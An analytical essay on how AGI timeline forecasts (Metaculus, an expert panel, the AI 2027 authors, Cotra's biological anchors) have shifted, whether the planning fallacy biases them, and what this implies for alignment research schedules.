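By early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI, by this definition, only about five years away. Over the year to February 2026, the median moved about two years later. It has since moved back to 15 April 2030, within two weeks of where it stood in February 2025. Meanwhile, the number of forecasters rose from about 1,500 to about 1,900, so some of the movement may come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds.

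The median Metaculus forecast for the easier question also moved later, from 11 December 2026 in December 2024 to 17 October 2027 in October 2025. Both dates were almost exactly two years away when forecasters gave them. Over those ten months, the predicted date moved back about as fast as time passed, as the planners' finish dates did in the psychology experiments.

Other forecasters have used the harder question's definition and reached quite different dates. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, and in 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely, and may have joined because they thought AI was important. 80,000 Hours has the same worry about Metaculus, whose AGI forecasters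 seem to be unusually interested in AI.

### The expert panel's date in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI, using its own definition. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

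The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date doesn't account for the one-in-five chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% to include it gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

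This is much later than the Metaculus date, and the definitions explain only part of the difference. The panel's definition demands more than Metaculus's on office work but doesn't require a robot. It is also easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical tasks, yet the date the panel gave in 2026 is later than the HLMI date from 2023. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered, since the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who work on AI.

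The disagreement makes it hard to say how wrong the older forecasts were. The date of 2061 that researchers gave in 2016 was probably decades too late if the Metaculus date of 2030 is right, but it may have been about right if the panel is correct.

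## Should today's forecasts be moved earlier?

The planning fallacy concerns people predicting their own work, so whether it applies to an AI forecast depends on who made it. A chief executive who announces what the company will build by next year is in much the same position as a student predicting when a thesis will be done. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, and nearly everyone on Metaculus, are predicting other people's work. A specialist in medical imaging, for example, has no plan or deadline for building human-level AI.

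### From one student to a whole field

The Waterloo observers expected other people to finish their work later than they actually did, but outside forecasters of AI may not make the same error. Buehler and colleagues describe a computer assignment that took only about an hour and that students could do on almost any day before the deadline. Students with a two-week deadline finished after 9.1 days on average, and those with one week after 4.3. The observers were mostly guessing how long someone would put off an hour's work, whereas the main unknown about human-level AI is how hard it is to build.

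The observers erred because they relied on an unrepresentative record, and that reason applies to today's forecasts better than the size of their error does. Anyone who forecasts AI from past rates of progress will predict milestones too late if progress speeds up and too early if it slows down. *Backward planning*, a study of planning methods, reports that planners of large construction projects have reduced their overruns by using the record of comparable projects. But those planners had finished projects to compare with, and nobody has built human-level AI.

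Forecasters with no project of their own can still be too optimistic. AI Impacts argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI research. In a set of published predictions, people working on AGI gave dates about twenty years earlier than other AI researchers. AI Impacts therefore thinks that experts' dates are probably too early, perhaps by decades, and mentions the planning fallacy as another possible cause. But some of the twenty-year gap may reflect knowledge rather than optimism. And if AI researchers were too optimistic in general, their forecasts of nearer milestones should also have been too early. Instead, the 2022 panel gave most of the milestones that AI soon reached less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

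### Forecasts that were too early

AI has a long history of overly optimistic forecasts. *Overly Optimistic AI Claims*, a list of failed predictions, includes Edward Feigenbaum's 1981 prediction that expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, would transform every industry within the decade. The market for them collapsed by the late 1980s. Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. The planning fallacy concerns forecasts about one's own work, and both men were building the technology they made predictions about, but they also had reasons to promote it.

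Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In autumn 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, put the chance of this at about 6%. It also argued that a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 had not come true.

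Redwood argued mainly that Anthropic's date required progress far above trend. The trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR's estimate for the Mythos preview passed three hours in May, so on that measure the sceptics underestimated progress too. Even so, progress looks behind Anthropic's forecast. Redwood calculated that staying on course for it would require AI to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers about twice as fast. Redwood would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI still can't do AI research without human help in July 2027.

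Forecasts on Metaculus's resolved AI questions show no clear bias toward expecting too much or too little progress. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias, because underestimates of benchmark scores offset overestimates of computing power and numbers of papers. The analyst doubted that some of the overestimated quantities measured AI progress at all, since one set of questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. But an earlier set of 34 questions showed no bias either, and a separate analysis of 64 questions in 2021 found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress.

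The Metaculus forecasts in Open Philanthropy's tournament were also imprecise. About 30% of them scored worse than a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the whole range. When forecasters overestimated a result, it was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Alexander reports that on yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 across all subjects. Errors like these are a reason to widen the ranges, which is a different correction from moving the median.

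### The authors of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have published enough forecasts to show how their views changed. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), except those in the last row, which were calculated by subtracting the 1.5 years by which the two shortened their forecasts in April 2026.

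| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later during 2025. Lifland cites corrections to AI Futures Project's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario, and the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) later put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

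They reversed course within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo now expected it to double every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, while both had previously assumed 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the length of task he thought AI would have to manage before it could replace a company's programmers, from three years to one. That second change was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and no new measurement required it.

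In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also made clear that their dates now assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the August figures aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

### When a forecaster should move early

Other forecasters revised their dates in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares dates from 15 people and groups. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The author had a feeling about which way the next revision would go and took that as a reason to revise now.

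A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, but thinks there is a 70% chance they will say 60% in a year and a 30% chance they will say 30%. The weighted average is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, so they should say 51% today.

But the principle applies to the average of possible future forecasts, not to the direction of the next revision. A forecaster at 40% might see an 80% chance of slipping to 35% in a quiet year and a 20% chance of jumping to 60% after a breakthrough. The average is still 40%, so the forecast needs no correction, even though the next revision will probably be downward. A run of revisions in one direction is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it looks. It is also a poor guide to the next revision. Dates had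 kept moving earlier up to the start of 2025, but most forecasters who revised their dates that year moved them later.

Past misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests when they share a cause. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of r, their average error is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with an average correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the move to earlier dates as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction sites and computing models all show it. But it also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. They were also all reacting to the same few language models.

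The right correction also differs from one forecaster to another. In January 2026 Cotra predicted which tasks AI would manage by the end of the year. In each of five areas, Cotra gave one task an 80% chance and a harder one 20%. Cotra reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by August AI had solved the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad and had arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal, which Cotra had given 20%. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had predicted, but over much the same period events ran slower than in *AI 2027*.

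Mechanically adjusting a ten-year forecast for Cotra's record would shorten it to about seven years, while adjusting it for the record of *AI 2027* would lengthen it. Cotra declined to apply her own record to the most extreme milestones, partly because the tasks in it were chosen for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Have forecasters already allowed for bias?

Alexander objects to adjustments of this kind in either direction. He thinks people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late each assume that only the other side is biased. The forecasters he knows already think hard about their own biases and try to allow for them, so moving their dates by a few years replaces the considered judgement of hundreds of people with a guess made on the spot. In 2023 he advised planning for AI that can do anything humans can in 10 to 40 years, with room for error on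 both sides.

This is a good argument against moving a date on a hunch, but a weaker one against a correction based on scored forecasts. People can think about a bias and still fail to correct it. The students who recalled usually finishing close to the deadline still predicted that they would finish earlier than they did. Forecasters can also correct in the wrong direction, as happened with the best-known AI forecast of 2020.

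Lifland was cautious for a different reason, despite having badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. When a reader suggested in 2022 that such misses should make people expect human-level AI sooner, Lifland replied that a few data points shouldn't count for too much. MATH and MMLU were, in Lifland's view, more relevant than the average AI question on Metaculus, but not by enough to outweigh the wider record, in which progress had been slightly slower than forecast. Lifland still moved the forecast for human-level AI from 2060 to 2050, partly because of MATH.

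The best reply is that the misses on benchmarks should get most of the weight, because benchmarks come closer to measuring what AI can do than counts of papers and supercomputers do. Lifland's own later dates suggest that a shift of ten years was too small. But forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close, so giving benchmarks the most weight is now a reason against a further correction.

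### Biological anchors and the faster trend

Whether old misses should affect new forecasts depends on what caused them and whether forecasters have since corrected the problem. The clearest case is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that matches humans, based on the human brain and other biological comparisons. She then projected how fast the available computation would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation because they get more out of each chip. Her median forecast for such an AI was about 2052.

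In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traces most of the error to the estimated growth in effective computation, which includes gains from algorithms. Cotra's report and a 2023 revision by Tom Davidson implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but data from Epoch AI put the real figure at about 10.7-fold. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were good, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year rather than the forecast 30%.

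Over five years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies computation by about 600, and growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 140,000. Closing the gap in Cotra's model, a factor of about a trillion, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Cotra acknowledged spending the least time on algorithms. The main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on such a narrow problem would be faster than progress towards human-level AI and so assumed a slower rate, which was a reasonable adjustment but made the forecast worse.

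When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030, close to the current Metaculus date. Anyone who now forecasts 2030 based on that model has already corrected the error in the 2020 forecast, and would be correcting it twice if they moved their date earlier because that forecast was too late. The case for moving earlier is stronger for forecasts that still use the old growth rates.

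A second cause is the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI ability. In the best fit for three of them, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, after an initial jump. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Here too, forecasters who extend the recent trend have already included the faster rate, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in April. Progress could also slow down again. The review of AGI forecasting cites an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032.

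### Scores and usefulness

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models against them directly. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. A forecast of AGI covers all kinds of work, so it could be right to expect higher test scores without expecting AGI any sooner.

The strongest evidence for a gap between scores and usefulness was a METR trial in early 2025. Experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. That result is now out of date. The August update cites a later METR study that found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up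 at about fourfold, but this figure should be treated with caution because programmers in the first trial misjudged how the tools affected their speed.

The update uses these speed-ups to forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It assumes that this will happen when AI makes programmers about 20 times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. If programmers now work u times as fast and the gain doubles every D months, the wait is D × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months. Kokotajlo's estimates of u = 2 and D = 5 give 21 months, or about May 2028.

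Starting instead from METR's lowest figure of 1.04 gives 44 months, and starting from Anthropic's fourfold figure gives 13. The dispute about how useful AI is today therefore changes the date by about two and a half years. Doubling D to ten months changes it by almost two years on Kokotajlo's estimates. Nobody has measured D well, and the doubling times come mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff and the judgement of a few researchers.

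Revenue is evidence of usefulness that doesn't depend on people's impressions of how fast they work, and forecasters underestimated it for 2025 by almost half. Epoch AI points out that this fits badly with the view that AI is becoming impressive quickly but useful slowly. Cotra, who placed third among the 421 people in that survey, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. But high revenue doesn't show that AI is close to doing whole jobs, because customers may pay a lot for an assistant that still can't replace anyone.

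### Alignment schedules

The planning fallacy applies most directly to the people trying to make advanced AI safe, because they are predicting how long their own work will take. Researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, may run late even if AI capabilities arrive early.

A planning exercise for alignment researchers from about 2022 works backward from a forecast to a deadline. It starts with 2036 as a date by which advanced AI might arrive and subtracts five years for putting a solution into practice, which leaves until 2031. It then halves the remaining time to allow for the planning fallacy, which gives researchers a target of 2026 for having a solution. The dates were only examples. One objection was that a theory finished in 2026 might not suit systems built decades later, and that alignment research is harder while models are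 small.

The two kinds of error add up. Suppose researchers expect AGI in ten years and a solution in eight, which leaves two years to spare. If AGI comes 20% sooner and the solution takes 25% longer, AGI arrives in year eight and the solution in year ten. *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment than it seems* argues that research progress is very hard to predict, so a solution could also come sooner than researchers expect. That is a fair reason not to be certain of failure, but a plan that depends on an early breakthrough leaves no spare time if the work runs late.

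The two dates may also depend on each other. Halstead suggests in the August update that alignment could become the bottleneck for automating programming, because companies can't hand over work to systems whose judgement they don't trust. In that case, slow progress on alignment would also delay the capabilities that make alignment urgent.
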